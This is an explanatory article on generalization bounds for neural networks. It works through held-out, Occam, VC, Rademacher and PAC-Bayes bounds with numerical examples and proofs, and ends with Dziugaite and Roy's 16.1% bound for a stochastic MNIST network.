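# Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks and How Loose They Are in Practice

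## What is a generalization bound, and when does it say nothing?

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how often a trained model will be wrong on new data. The limit is computed from available data, using quantities such as the model's mistakes on its training examples and some measure of its complexity. The classical theory goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971, and it can give usable numbers for simple models. But neural networks of realistic size often have more adjustable weights than training examples, and for a long time the theorems could only limit their error rates to some figure above 100%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed a limit of 16.1% for a randomized network that classifies handwritten digits,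 and tighter limits have followed. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) still describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than an ordinary estimate from a held-out test set.

Although a test set does better, there are two reasons to want a bound. First, examples set aside for testing cannot also be used for training, which hurts when data are scarce. Second, a test set measures how well a network performs but doesn't explain why. If a theorem derives a low error rate from some property of the trained network, that property is at least a candidate explanation for why the network works.

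### True error and its relatives

One of the networks that Dziugaite and Roy trained distinguishes the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Its inputs are 28-by-28-pixel images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It has 600 hidden units between input and output, and about 471,000 weights in total. Training adjusted the weights step by step to reduce the network's mistakes on 55,000 labeled images. The trained network misclassified about 0.1% of those images and 1.8% of 10,000 others that were not used in training.

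The 0.1% is the network's *training error* and the 1.8% is its *test error*. Users care about the *true error*, the probability that the network is wrong on a fresh image from the same source. Here "the same source" means we assume that all training, test and future images come independently from one unchanging probability distribution (i.i.d., or "independent and identically distributed"). Nobody knows this distribution, so nobody can compute the true error, but a bound can limit the range it lies in. The *generalization gap* is the true error minus the training error, about 1.7 percentage points here if the test error is a good estimate of the true error.

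Because the data are drawn at random, any limit computed from them can fail by chance. δ is the probability of drawing data for which the limit fails. A limit with δ = 0.05 holds with 95% confidence.

### The held-out bound

The simplest bound uses the test images alone. Suppose the network has true error p. Each test image is then a coin flip that comes up "mistake" with probability p, and the number of mistakes on m images follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses. If p were large, a small number of mistakes would be very unlikely. So take the largest p for which the observed count, or a smaller one, still has probability at least δ. That value is the limit. It fails only if the count lands in a tail whose probability is below δ. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives this argument along with two looser versions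 that need no table of binomials. Writing q for the test error, the first is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m,

which one solves numerically for p, and the second is

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

For 180 mistakes on 10,000 images at δ = 0.05, the exact calculation limits the true error to about 2.0%, the first formula to about 2.1% and the square-root formula to about 3.0%. The square-root formula is looser because it allows for the variance of a 50% error rate, which is much larger than the variance at 2%.

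This calculation uses neither the 471,000 weights nor the training method, so it would be the same for a network of any size. The resulting bound is also about as tight as a bound can be. Langford notes that for any classifier with a large enough true error, the exact version fails about a fraction δ of the time.

The argument needs independent images and a classifier fixed before anyone looks at them. MNIST does not fully meet either condition. According to *Cold Case* (2019), which traces the dataset's history, the digits of 250 writers in one of MNIST's source sets went into the training set and those of 250 other writers into the test set. One person's sevens tend to look alike, so the images are not quite independent. Hundreds of publications have also reported results on the same 10,000 test images, so a researcher who adopts a method because it scored well on them has indirectly looked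 at the test set.

### Why the training images need another argument

The same calculation fails on the training images. With about 55 mistakes in 55,000, the first formula would limit the true error to 0.14% with 95% confidence, but the error on the test images is more than ten times as high. The formula treats each image as a coin flip, with probability p of an error. That is right for a classifier fixed in advance, but training picked these weights because they do well on these images.

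For example, suppose 1,024 programs each have a random answer, fixed in advance, for every possible image, so that each has a true error of about 50%. All of them are tested on the same ten images. Any one program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, and the held-out bound is valid for any one program considered alone. But the chance that at least one of the 1,024 gets all ten right is about 63%. Someone who picks the best scorer and reports its score on those ten images will therefore, more often than not, report a perfect score for a program with a true error of about 50%.

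The repair rests on the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. With M classifiers to choose from, allow each one's limit a failure probability of only δ/M. The chance that any limit fails is then at most δ, so all M hold together, including the one for the classifier that training ends up picking. Replacing δ with δ/M in the square-root formula gives, for n training examples,

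true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

For the program with the perfect record this comes to about 70%. That is useless, and rightly so.

Nothing requires equal shares. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) speak of δ as a confidence budget to distribute among the classifiers, and a sensible way to distribute it is by length of description. Before seeing the training data, fix a code that writes each classifier as a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. For every code of this kind, the numbers 2^−L, summed over all classifiers with L the length of each one's string, come to at most 1. A classifier with an L-bit code can therefore have the share δ · 2^−L, and the formula becomes

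true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

This is the *Occam bound*, named after the medieval maxim that favors simple explanations. Short descriptions get a small penalty because there are few of them, so each can have a large share of the budget. Langford also proves that the bound can't be improved much in general. For any way of sharing out the budget, there are learning problems on which the bound fails with probability at least δ − δ². If the bound is loose for some network, a cleverer proof from the same ingredients won't tighten it much. That requires more information about the network or the data.

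### A limit of 970%

The obvious way to encode the digit network is to write each of its 471,000 weights in the usual 32 bits, which makes L about 15.1 million. Multiplying by ln 2 gives 10.4 million, dividing by 2 × 55,000 gives 95, and the square root of 95 is about 9.7. The term with δ is too small to matter. The theorem therefore limits the network's true error to about 970%, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

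A bound of this kind is *vacuous*. In the weaker sense, this means that the bound is at least 100%, the highest error any classifier can have. In the stricter sense, it means that the bound is no better than the error of random guessing, which is 50% for this two-class task. The bound would fall below 100% if the network could be encoded in less than about 159,000 bits, a third of a bit per weight. Getting it below 50% would take a code of less than about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, while the network's uncompressed file takes up 1.9 megabytes. The sharper logarithmic formula can never exceed 100%, but it doesn't help with the 32-bit code, for which it gives 100% to more than eighty decimal places.

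### Bounds for a whole class of networks

Classical theory relies on *uniform convergence* instead of writing the network down. Uniform convergence means that training error and true error are close for every classifier in a class at once. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) expresses this as the largest gap, over all members of the class, between a member's average on the sample and its average under the distribution. If the largest gap is small, the gap is also small for whichever member training selects. For a neural network, the class is everything the architecture can compute under any setting of its weights. That class is infinite if weights can be any real numbers, so its size needs a measure other than ln M.

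The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points to which the class can assign two labels in every possible way. The class is said to "shatter" such a set. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. A class has uniform convergence, whatever the distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The number of parameters does not determine the VC dimension. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recall that the sine curves sin(αx) have infinite VC dimension despite having only one parameter, α. For networks of ReLU units (which pass positive inputs on and output zero otherwise), Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the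 largest VC dimension grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of weights. For the digit network, Dziugaite and Roy give an upper limit of 26 million. The penalty in a VC bound grows like the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to n, which here is about 22 before any constants. A tighter estimate of the VC dimension would not solve the problem, because the VC dimension is typically at least the number of weights, and a first layer of just 72 hidden units, each connected to 784 pixels, already has more weights than there are training images.

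*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels on the actual training inputs. Coin flips replace the true labels, and the member of the class that best matches the flips is scored from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this best score over many rounds of flips, and the usual bound for two-class problems adds it to the training error. Dziugaite and Roy in effect ran one round. They trained the same architecture, with 600 hidden units, on MNIST images with coin-flip labels, and after 120 passes through the data it got only 0.7% of them wrong. That is an agreement of about 0.99, which puts the limit on true error at about 99%. They also tested a bound that shrinks the class by admitting only networks with small weights. In ordinary training, this bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through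 the data. Forcing the weights to stay small enough brought the limit below 100%, but not below the 50% error of guessing, and by then the network was getting 20% to 30% of its training images wrong.

In each case, the reason is that a bound for the whole class must hold for its worst member, and this class includes networks that fit all the training images but do no better than chance on other images. The problem persists at larger scale. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) still lists VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as giving vacuous bounds for modern models.

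### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained several standard networks on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Then they replaced every training label with a random class and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The labels now had no relation to the images, so they expected training to stall or at least slow down a great deal. It didn't stall, and it took only a small constant factor longer.

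| Network | Weights | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

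Inception and AlexNet are networks designed for images. Random guessing among ten classes gives a 90% error rate. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels without being tuned for the task. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

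A bound on the generalization gap that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and δ must hold for every distribution, including images with random labels. The Inception network has a gap of about 90 points on those, so a valid bound must be at least that large. The bound is the same when the labels are true, because the architecture and the number of examples are the same, but the gap is then about 14 points. Letting the bound also depend on the images or the training procedure would not change this, because these too were the same in both runs.

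Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random-label experiment also rules out the possibility that training reaches only a simple class of functions. Training may reach far fewer functions than the architecture can express, but it did reach networks that fit random labels. If the reachable class were simple, training could not have fit those labels, and the training error would have been high.

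Regularization does not explain the difference either. The runs in the table used none of the usual methods, such as penalizing large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the images. Adding both lowers Inception's test error on true labels from 14.25% to 10.95%, a small improvement compared with the gap to 90%.

None of this contradicts the classical theorems, which give a guarantee only when the class is simple. A complex class can still do well on the distributions that occur in practice. But the experiment shows that architecture alone cannot explain good performance, so any quantity that does explain it must change when the labels change. Later impossibility results for uniform convergence go further.

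The Occam bound meets that condition, because L belongs to the particular trained network. If a network reproduces 55,000 coin-flip labels, anyone with the images and the network's code can recover the flips, and no code fixed in advance can be expected to store them in much less than 55,000 bits. With L = n the penalty is √(ln 2 / 2), or about 59%, so the bound for a network that has memorized random labels stays above the 50% error of guessing, as it should. True labels don't require such a long code, so the bound can be lower for a network that fits them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization, only a different choice among bounds that had existed for decades. Whether those bounds explain that much is open to dispute. The 970% came from recording every weight to 32 bits, which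 is more precision than most networks need, since they give nearly the same answers when their weights shift a little.

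## How does a PAC-Bayes bound work?

A PAC-Bayes bound covers many networks with slightly different weights at once, so it includes no penalty for unneeded precision in the weights. It limits the average true error of classifiers drawn from a probability distribution called the *posterior* Q. To classify each image, one draws a new classifier at random from Q and uses its answer. If the classifiers are neural networks with the same architecture, this makes a *stochastic network*, whose weights change from one prediction to the next. The bound's penalty depends on how far Q is from another distribution, the *prior* P, which must be fixed before seeing the training data.

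"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) traces the phrase to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but here the prior P need not express anyone's beliefs, and the posterior Q need not come from Bayes' rule. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose, but the bound still holds.

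### The theorem

Take at least eight i.i.d. training examples, and fix P and δ in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the following holds for all posteriors Q at once:

kl(q, p) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

Here q is the training error of Q, averaged over classifiers drawn from it, and p is the average true error, which we want to limit. The function on the left is

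kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

the same expression as in the logarithmic held-out bound. It is zero when q and p are equal and grows as they separate.

KL(Q‖P), in capitals, is the *KL divergence* between posterior and prior. It is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over classifiers h drawn from Q. If the weights are continuous, Q(h) and P(h) are probability densities instead of probabilities. The divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is zero when Q equals P, and infinite when Q puts probability on classifiers that P rules out.

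If Q equals P, nothing has been learned from the data, so KL(Q‖P) is zero and the right-hand side is the one in the held-out bound plus ln(2√n)/n. At the other extreme, Q puts all its weight on one classifier h. Then KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), and the theorem becomes the Occam bound, again apart from the ln(2√n).

If Q puts all its probability on one exact setting of real-valued weights, the divergence is infinite, because a continuous prior gives that setting probability zero. Q therefore has to spread over a region, which is why the theorem is about stochastic networks. Langford, Seeger and Megiddo (2001), in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, did not think this was a serious restriction in practice, since a small shift in a model's parameters usually changes its predictions only a little.

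However, the bound limits only the average true error. An average of 2% is compatible with a 10% chance of drawing a network that is wrong 20% of the time. Alquier also gives a version for a single draw, which replaces the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) with its value for the classifier drawn. That version fails with probability at most δ over the data and the draw together.

### A thousand classifiers

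Suppose there are 1,000 classifiers, the prior gives each of them probability 1/1,000, and one of them makes no mistakes on 1,000 training examples. Let Q always choose that one. The divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With δ = 0.05, the other term is ln(2√1,000/0.05), or 7.1 nats. The right-hand side is therefore 14.05/1,000, about 0.014.

When the training error is zero, kl(0, p) equals −ln(1 − p), so the true error is at most 1 − e^(−0.014), or about 1.4%. The Occam bound, which is a plain union bound, would give 1.0%. The PAC-Bayes theorem is slightly looser for a single classifier because of the extra ln(2√n) term.

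The bound is tighter when many classifiers fit the data. If 100 of the 1,000 make no training mistakes and Q chooses among them at random, the divergence falls to ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and the limit to 0.94%. If 500 make no mistakes, the divergence is ln 2 and the limit is 0.78%. The divergence depends on the share of the prior that Q covers, so it is smaller when Q is spread over many classifiers than when Q singles out one.

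### Solving for the true error

When the training error is above zero, there is no simple formula for p, but it is easy to compute numerically. For a fixed q, kl(q, p) rises as p goes from q to 1. The limit is the largest p for which kl(q, p) is at most c, where c is the right-hand side.

For example, if q = 2% and c = 0.05, the first midpoint, between 2% and 100%, is 51%. There kl is 0.61, which exceeds c, so the limit is below 51%. The next two midpoints, 26.5% and 14.25%, give 0.23 and 0.092, which are also too large. The next, 8.1%, gives 0.035, so the limit is between 8.1% and 14.25%. Further halving gives 9.9%, and twenty steps determine the limit to within a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Dziugaite and Roy used Newton's method, which needs fewer steps.

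Many papers use a simpler form instead. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(q, p) is at least 2(p − q)², which turns the theorem into

true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

This form is convenient for calculus, but it is much looser when the training error is low. The table compares the two forms for c = 0.01405, the value in the example with 1,000 classifiers.

| Training error | Limit from kl | Limit from the square-root form |
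|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4% | 8.4% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 18.4% |
| 30% | 38.0% | 38.4% |

The square-root form is loose here for the same reason as in the held-out bound. At zero training error, the kl limit shrinks roughly in proportion to c, and the square-root limit roughly in proportion to √c. Certifying a true error of 1% for the perfect classifier among the thousand takes about 1,400 examples with the kl form and about 81,000 with the square-root form. The difference matters for neural networks because they often fit their training data almost perfectly.

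Some explicit formulas keep most of the advantage. One that Alquier credits to Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin limits the true error to q + √(2qc) + 2c. When the training error q is zero, this limit is 2c, or 2.8% in the example.

### The proof

Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004), proved the theorem in the form above. The steps below are Maurer's in a slightly different order. Write q(h) and p(h) for the training error and true error of a single classifier h. The proof keeps track of the quantity

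exp(n · kl(q(h), p(h))),

which is 1 when the training error equals the true error and becomes enormous when the training error is badly misleading.

Start with one classifier, fixed in advance. Because the examples are i.i.d., its number of training mistakes k follows the binomial distribution, and we can average the quantity over all possible training sets. The powers of p(h) in the binomial probabilities cancel those in the exponential, which leaves

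the sum over k = 0, 1, …, n of C(n, k) · (k/n)^k · (1 − k/n)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. The unknown true error has disappeared. Each term is the probability that a coin with bias k/n comes up heads exactly k times in n tosses. No probability exceeds 1, so the sum is at most n + 1, which already gives a usable theorem. But most of the terms are much smaller. For example, a fair coin tossed 1,000 times gives exactly 500 heads only 2.5% of the time. Maurer added up the terms with Stirling's approximation for factorials and found that the sum is at most 2√n for n of at least 8.

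For every classifier h, the average of exp(n · kl(q(h), p(h))) over training sets is at most 2√n, so it is also at most 2√n when we average over classifiers drawn from the prior P. We can take the two averages in either order because P does not depend on the training set. So if A is the average over P for one particular training set, then A is at most 2√n on average over training sets. This step needs a prior fixed in advance, because someone who chose P after seeing the data could put all its weight on the classifiers with the most misleading training errors, and A could then be far larger.

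*Markov's inequality* states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Therefore A is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of the proof does not depend on chance, so if the data satisfy this bound on A, the remaining steps hold for every Q, including one produced by training on the data.

A is an average over the prior, but the theorem is about the posterior. The link between them is the *change of measure*. For any function f of the classifier,

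average of f over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^f over P).

Suppose Q covers a thousandth of the prior and f is constant there. That region alone makes the prior average of e^f at least e^f/1,000, so f can exceed the logarithm of that average by at most ln 1,000. In general, a classifier h contributes P(h) · e^f(h) to the prior average, which equals Q(h) · exp(f(h) − ln(Q(h)/P(h))). The prior average of e^f is therefore at least the posterior average of exp(f − ln(Q/P)). By *Jensen's inequality*, an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average exponent, which here is the posterior average of f minus KL(Q‖P). Taking logarithms gives the inequality.

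With f(h) = n · kl(q(h), p(h)), the change of measure shows that n times the posterior average of kl(q(h), p(h)) is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). Because kl is convex, Jensen's inequality applies again, and kl(q, p), where q and p are the average errors, is at most the posterior average of kl(q(h), p(h)). Dividing by n gives the bound.

Maurer considered Markov's inequality the loosest step in the proof. The sum in the first step is at least √n, so removing the √n would need a different kind of proof. An earlier version of the theorem had 2n instead of 2√n, and n − 1 instead of n. Maurer called the improvement "not spectacular", but for n = 10,000 it lowers the probability that the same limit fails from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000.

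### Catoni's bound and the Gibbs posterior

A variant by the statistician Olivier Catoni shows what the best posterior looks like. Choose a number λ > 0 in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

true error ≤ training error + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

Alquier proves this the same way, but tracks exp(λ(p(h) − q(h))) instead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, shows that the average of this quantity over training sets is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). This removes the √n but requires choosing λ. A larger λ puts more emphasis on fitting the data and less on staying near the prior.

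Since KL(Q‖P) now enters linearly, we can find the Q that minimizes the bound exactly. It is the *Gibbs posterior*:

Q(h) is proportional to P(h) · e^(−λ q(h)).

The name "Gibbs posterior" comes from statistical physics, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Substituting f(h) = −λ q(h) into the change of measure gives a lower bound, independent of Q, on λ times the training error plus KL(Q‖P). The Gibbs posterior attains this lower bound, so it minimizes the sum.

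For the 1,000 classifiers and 1,000 examples, the best λ for a single perfect classifier is about 281. With that λ, one extra training mistake reduces a classifier's weight in the Gibbs posterior by a quarter, and ten extra mistakes reduce it by 94%. The limit for the perfect classifier comes to 7.0%, which is about as weak as the square-root form. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, has a curved version that keeps the accuracy near zero:

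true error ≤ (1 − exp(−(λq + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)) / (1 − e^(−λ/n)).

For the perfect classifier and a large λ, this gives 1.0%, the same as the plain union bound.

A union bound over a list of λ values makes it valid to pick the best one using the data, which a bound for a single fixed λ doesn't allow. The powers of e between 1 and 1,000 give seven candidates, so choosing among them adds ln 7, or 1.9 nats, to the bound's complexity term. Alquier warns that if the bound is loose, the λ that minimizes it is unlikely to give a posterior that predicts well.

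Pascal Germain and colleagues proved a general theorem that gives a bound for each choice of convex function used to compare q with p. The kl form and Catoni's curved form are both special cases. According to Alquier, it seems that no choice of function would beat the kl form on average by more than the ln(2√n) term. A better inequality can therefore save only a few nats, whereas KL(Q‖P) can be in the thousands for a large network, so most of the effort goes into finding a P and Q that are close together.

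### What it costs to move the weights

For neural networks, both distributions are usually Gaussian, which makes the divergence easy to compute. In a network with d weights, let the prior scatter each weight around some starting value with standard deviation σ. Let the posterior scatter them with standard deviation s around new values, at a distance r from the old ones. Then

KL(Q‖P) = r²/(2σ²) + (d/2) · (s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²)).

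If s equals σ, the second term is zero, and moving the center by a distance r adds r²/(2σ²) nats to the KL divergence. This amount depends on the total distance, not on the number of weights. A move of one standard deviation adds half a nat, and a move of ten standard deviations adds 50.

Langford applied this to linear classifiers, which decide by the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. The prior is a Gaussian with σ = 1 centered at zero. The posterior has the same width but is shifted a distance μ in the direction of the trained weights, so the KL divergence between the two is μ²/2. Suppose each of 1,000 training examples lies within 60 degrees of the trained direction, or of its opposite for the other class. With μ = 6, weights drawn from the posterior misclassify each example at most 0.13% of the time. The divergence is 18 nats, and at δ = 0.05 the bound on true error is about 3.0%,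 whether there are ten input features or a million. A larger μ would reduce the training error further but increase the divergence.

The number of weights matters if many of them have to move. The digit network has 471,000 weights and 55,000 training images. If each weight moves by one σ, the KL divergence is 235,500 nats, and the bound on the error rate is 98.6% even if the network makes no training mistakes. If each weight moves by only a tenth of σ, the divergence is 2,355 nats and the bound is 4.2%, again with no training mistakes.

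The second term of the formula grows as the weights are specified more precisely. A weight that can vary as widely as it does under the prior adds nothing. Restricting it to a tenth of that width makes it contribute 1.8 nats, and restricting it to a hundredth makes it contribute 4.1. Each further decimal digit adds about 2.3 nats. For comparison, the 32-bit code behind the 970% limit uses 22 nats for every weight. Even modest precision adds a lot when there are this many weights. Narrowing all 471,000 to nine-tenths of the prior's width would add about 4,900 nats.

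The training error around the trained weights limits how wide the posterior can be. If the error stays low when all the weights shift at random by a fair amount, the network is in a *flat minimum*, and a wide posterior has nearly the same training error as the network itself. In a sharp minimum, a small shift causes many mistakes, so the posterior must either be narrow, which raises the divergence, or have a higher training error. A wide region of good weights lowers the divergence because it takes up more of the prior, just as 100 perfect classifiers gave a lower divergence than one.

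The same idea can be stated in terms of codes. The *minimum description length* principle favors the model with the shortest total description, counting both the model itself and its errors on the data. Weights in a flat minimum need fewer digits, so their description is shorter. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp turned this into a training method in 1993. Dziugaite and Roy describe the method as minimizing the sum of the squared error on the training data and the KL divergence between a posterior and a prior over the weights. Hinton and van Camp tried it on networks with hundreds of inputs and four hidden units, but did not compute a bound on true error. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an algorithm that searches for flat minima directly. It maximizes the volume of the region of weight space where the network behaves similarly, while keeping training error low.

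### From the first theorems to small networks

The theorems began separately from this work on neural networks. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian method in 1997, and McAllester published *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* in 1998. According to the abstract of the 1999 journal version, the aim was to let a prior encode what one expects of a problem while keeping a guarantee that holds for any i.i.d. data. The abstract also presents the theorems as an alternative to the VC dimension. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) gives a square-root bound for arbitrary posteriors. In the version Langford and colleagues quoted in 2001, the bound would be 9.7% for the perfect classifier among the thousand. John Langford and Matthias Seeger replaced the square root with kl in 2001, and Maurer refined the result in 2004.

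Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, applied the theorem to neural networks. They first trained a network in the ordinary way. Then, for each weight, they found the amount of Gaussian noise that lowered training accuracy by a set amount, 1% or 5%, with the other weights unchanged. Adding noise to all the weights at once lowered accuracy further, so they scaled the noise down until the total drop matched the target. The resulting posterior was wider for weights that mattered less to accuracy. The prior was a Gaussian centered at zero, whose width they chose from a list using a union bound. They estimated the stochastic network's training error by sampling many sets of weights, and allowed for the error of that estimate in the final bound.

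Their networks had only two hidden units. One was trained on 100 examples of an artificial problem in which 24 of the 25 inputs were pure noise, and another on 200 examples from ADULT, a standard set of census records. The resulting limits were below 100%, and two to three orders of magnitude lower than those from the best earlier bound for ordinary networks. Langford and Caruana noted that the comparison wasn't quite fair, since the kl form can't exceed 100%. They also had to guess a constant in the earlier bound. On ADULT, the noise added to make the network stochastic typically raised its true error by only about half a percentage point.

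They also checked whether the bound could show when to stop training. The bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both problems. The true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the artificial problem and about 18,000 on ADULT, so the bound was only a rough guide.

The method doesn't work for large networks. Dziugaite and Roy explain that when a network has far more weights than it needs, a single weight often has a negligible effect on the training error. Testing the weights one at a time then reveals little about how much noise they can tolerate together.

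## What did Dziugaite and Roy prove about MNIST?

Dziugaite and Roy proved that a stochastic version of the 600-unit digit network has a true error of at most 16.1%, with 96.5% confidence. They ran gradient descent on the bound itself, adjusting the noise on all the weights together instead of testing one weight at a time. This is valid because the theorem holds for every posterior at once, as Langford and Caruana had already noted. Alquier mentions earlier work that minimized a PAC-Bayes bound by stochastic gradient descent, but for linear classifiers. Dziugaite and Roy's networks had between 6 and 43 weights per training image.

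### The networks and the prior

Dziugaite and Roy reduced MNIST to two classes, labeled 1 and −1, so they could use standard PAC-Bayes bounds. Their networks were fully connected, meaning each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and had one to three hidden layers of ReLU units. They drew the starting weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations.

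They first trained each network in the usual way, with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which computes the loss on a small batch of images (100 here), shifts all the weights slightly to lower that loss, and repeats with the next batch. After 20 passes through the data, the training error was 0.2% or less. The resulting network has fixed weights and is called the "SGD network" below.

The posterior Q is a Gaussian that gives each weight its own center and variance. The prior P is a Gaussian with a single variance, λ, for all the weights. Dziugaite and Roy center the prior at the starting weights, whereas Langford and Caruana centered theirs at zero. This is legitimate because the starting weights are drawn at random and contain no information about the images.

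The bound depends heavily on where the prior is centered. When the search for a posterior begins, λ is e^−6, a standard deviation of about 0.05. At that width, a posterior centered on the starting weights would be about 118,000 nats away from a prior centered at zero, before the network had learned anything. That distance alone would put the error bound at 88%, even with no training mistakes. Dziugaite and Roy report much better bounds when the prior is centered on the random starting weights instead, and they attribute the improvement to symmetry. Swapping hidden units leaves a network's output unchanged, and the random starting weights already determine one arrangement of those units.

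No single variance λ suits every network, but choosing the best one after seeing the data loosens the bound. The allowed values were 0.1 · e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, ..., so each is 1% smaller than the one before. The j-th value gets a share 6/(π²j²) of δ. These shares add up to 1, so a union bound covers the whole infinite list. The starting value, e^−6, is close to the 370th on the list, and choosing it adds about 12 nats to the bound's complexity term.

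### Gradient descent on the bound

With this prior, the right-hand side of the theorem is

B = (KL(Q‖P) + 2 ln(100 ln(0.1/λ)) + ln(π²n/(6δ))) / (n − 1),

where δ = 0.025 and n = 55,000. The formula comes from a version of the theorem older than Maurer's, which would save about 5 nats.

Ideally, one would look for the Q with the lowest limit after solving kl(q, p) = B for p. Gradient descent needs something smoother, so Dziugaite and Roy minimized

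average logistic loss of Q on the training images + √(B/2).

The *logistic loss* on one image is log₂(1 + e^(−yŷ)), where y is the label and ŷ is the network's output, whose sign gives the predicted class. It replaces the training error, which has a slope of zero almost everywhere because it changes only in jumps. The logistic loss is 1 when the output is zero, shrinks as the output becomes more confidently right, and grows as it becomes more confidently wrong. It is never less than the 0 or 1 that the image adds to the error count.

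The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. The inequality is loose at low training error, but the square-root form still has a useful slope where the limit exceeds 100% and the kl form is almost flat. Both substitutions can only raise the value, so a low value of this formula guarantees a low bound. Dziugaite and Roy also tried a formula without the square root, close to the one Hinton and van Camp minimized in 1993, and the results were no different.

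Each step of the optimization works as follows:

1. For every weight, draw a random number from a standard Gaussian, multiply it by that weight's current standard deviation, and add the result to the weight's current center.
2. Run the network with these weights on all 55,000 training images and compute its average logistic loss.
3. Add √(B/2), and compute how the sum would change with each center, each standard deviation and λ.
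4. Change all of these a little in the direction that lowers the sum.

The loss of a single noisy network is a rough estimate of the average loss over Q, but it is right on average, so the errors largely cancel over many small steps. For the 600-unit network, the optimization adjusts about 943,000 numbers, two for each weight and one for the prior. Minimizing the B term moves the variances toward λ and the centers toward the starting weights, while minimizing the loss term moves them toward values that keep the images correctly classified.

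Dziugaite and Roy took 200,000 steps to search for a posterior, and they cut the step size to a tenth of its earlier value for the last 50,000. They tuned the step size so that the sum fell smoothly. Every step used the full training set, so the search went through the images 200,000 times, compared with 20 times for the original training.

### From 5,144 nats to 16.1%

The final bound again uses the actual error count and the kl form. It depends on q, an average over infinitely many networks, so Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks from the finished posterior, averaged their training errors, and computed an upper limit on q that fails with probability at most 0.01. With so many draws, the limit is only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points above the observed average. For the 600-unit network, the limit is 2.8%. Adding the 0.01 to the δ of 0.025 gives a total failure probability of at most 0.035,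 which is why the bound holds with 96.5% confidence.

The published KL divergence for this network is 5,144 nats. The rest of the calculation below is a reconstruction, because it assumes that λ ended up near its starting value of e^−6. In that case the two logarithms in B come to about 27 nats, and

B = (5,144 + 27) / 54,999 ≈ 0.094.

Solving kl(0.028, p) = 0.094 gives p = 0.161, the published bound. Using the weaker square-root form in this last step would have given 0.028 + √(0.094/2), or about 0.245, which is more than eight percentage points higher.

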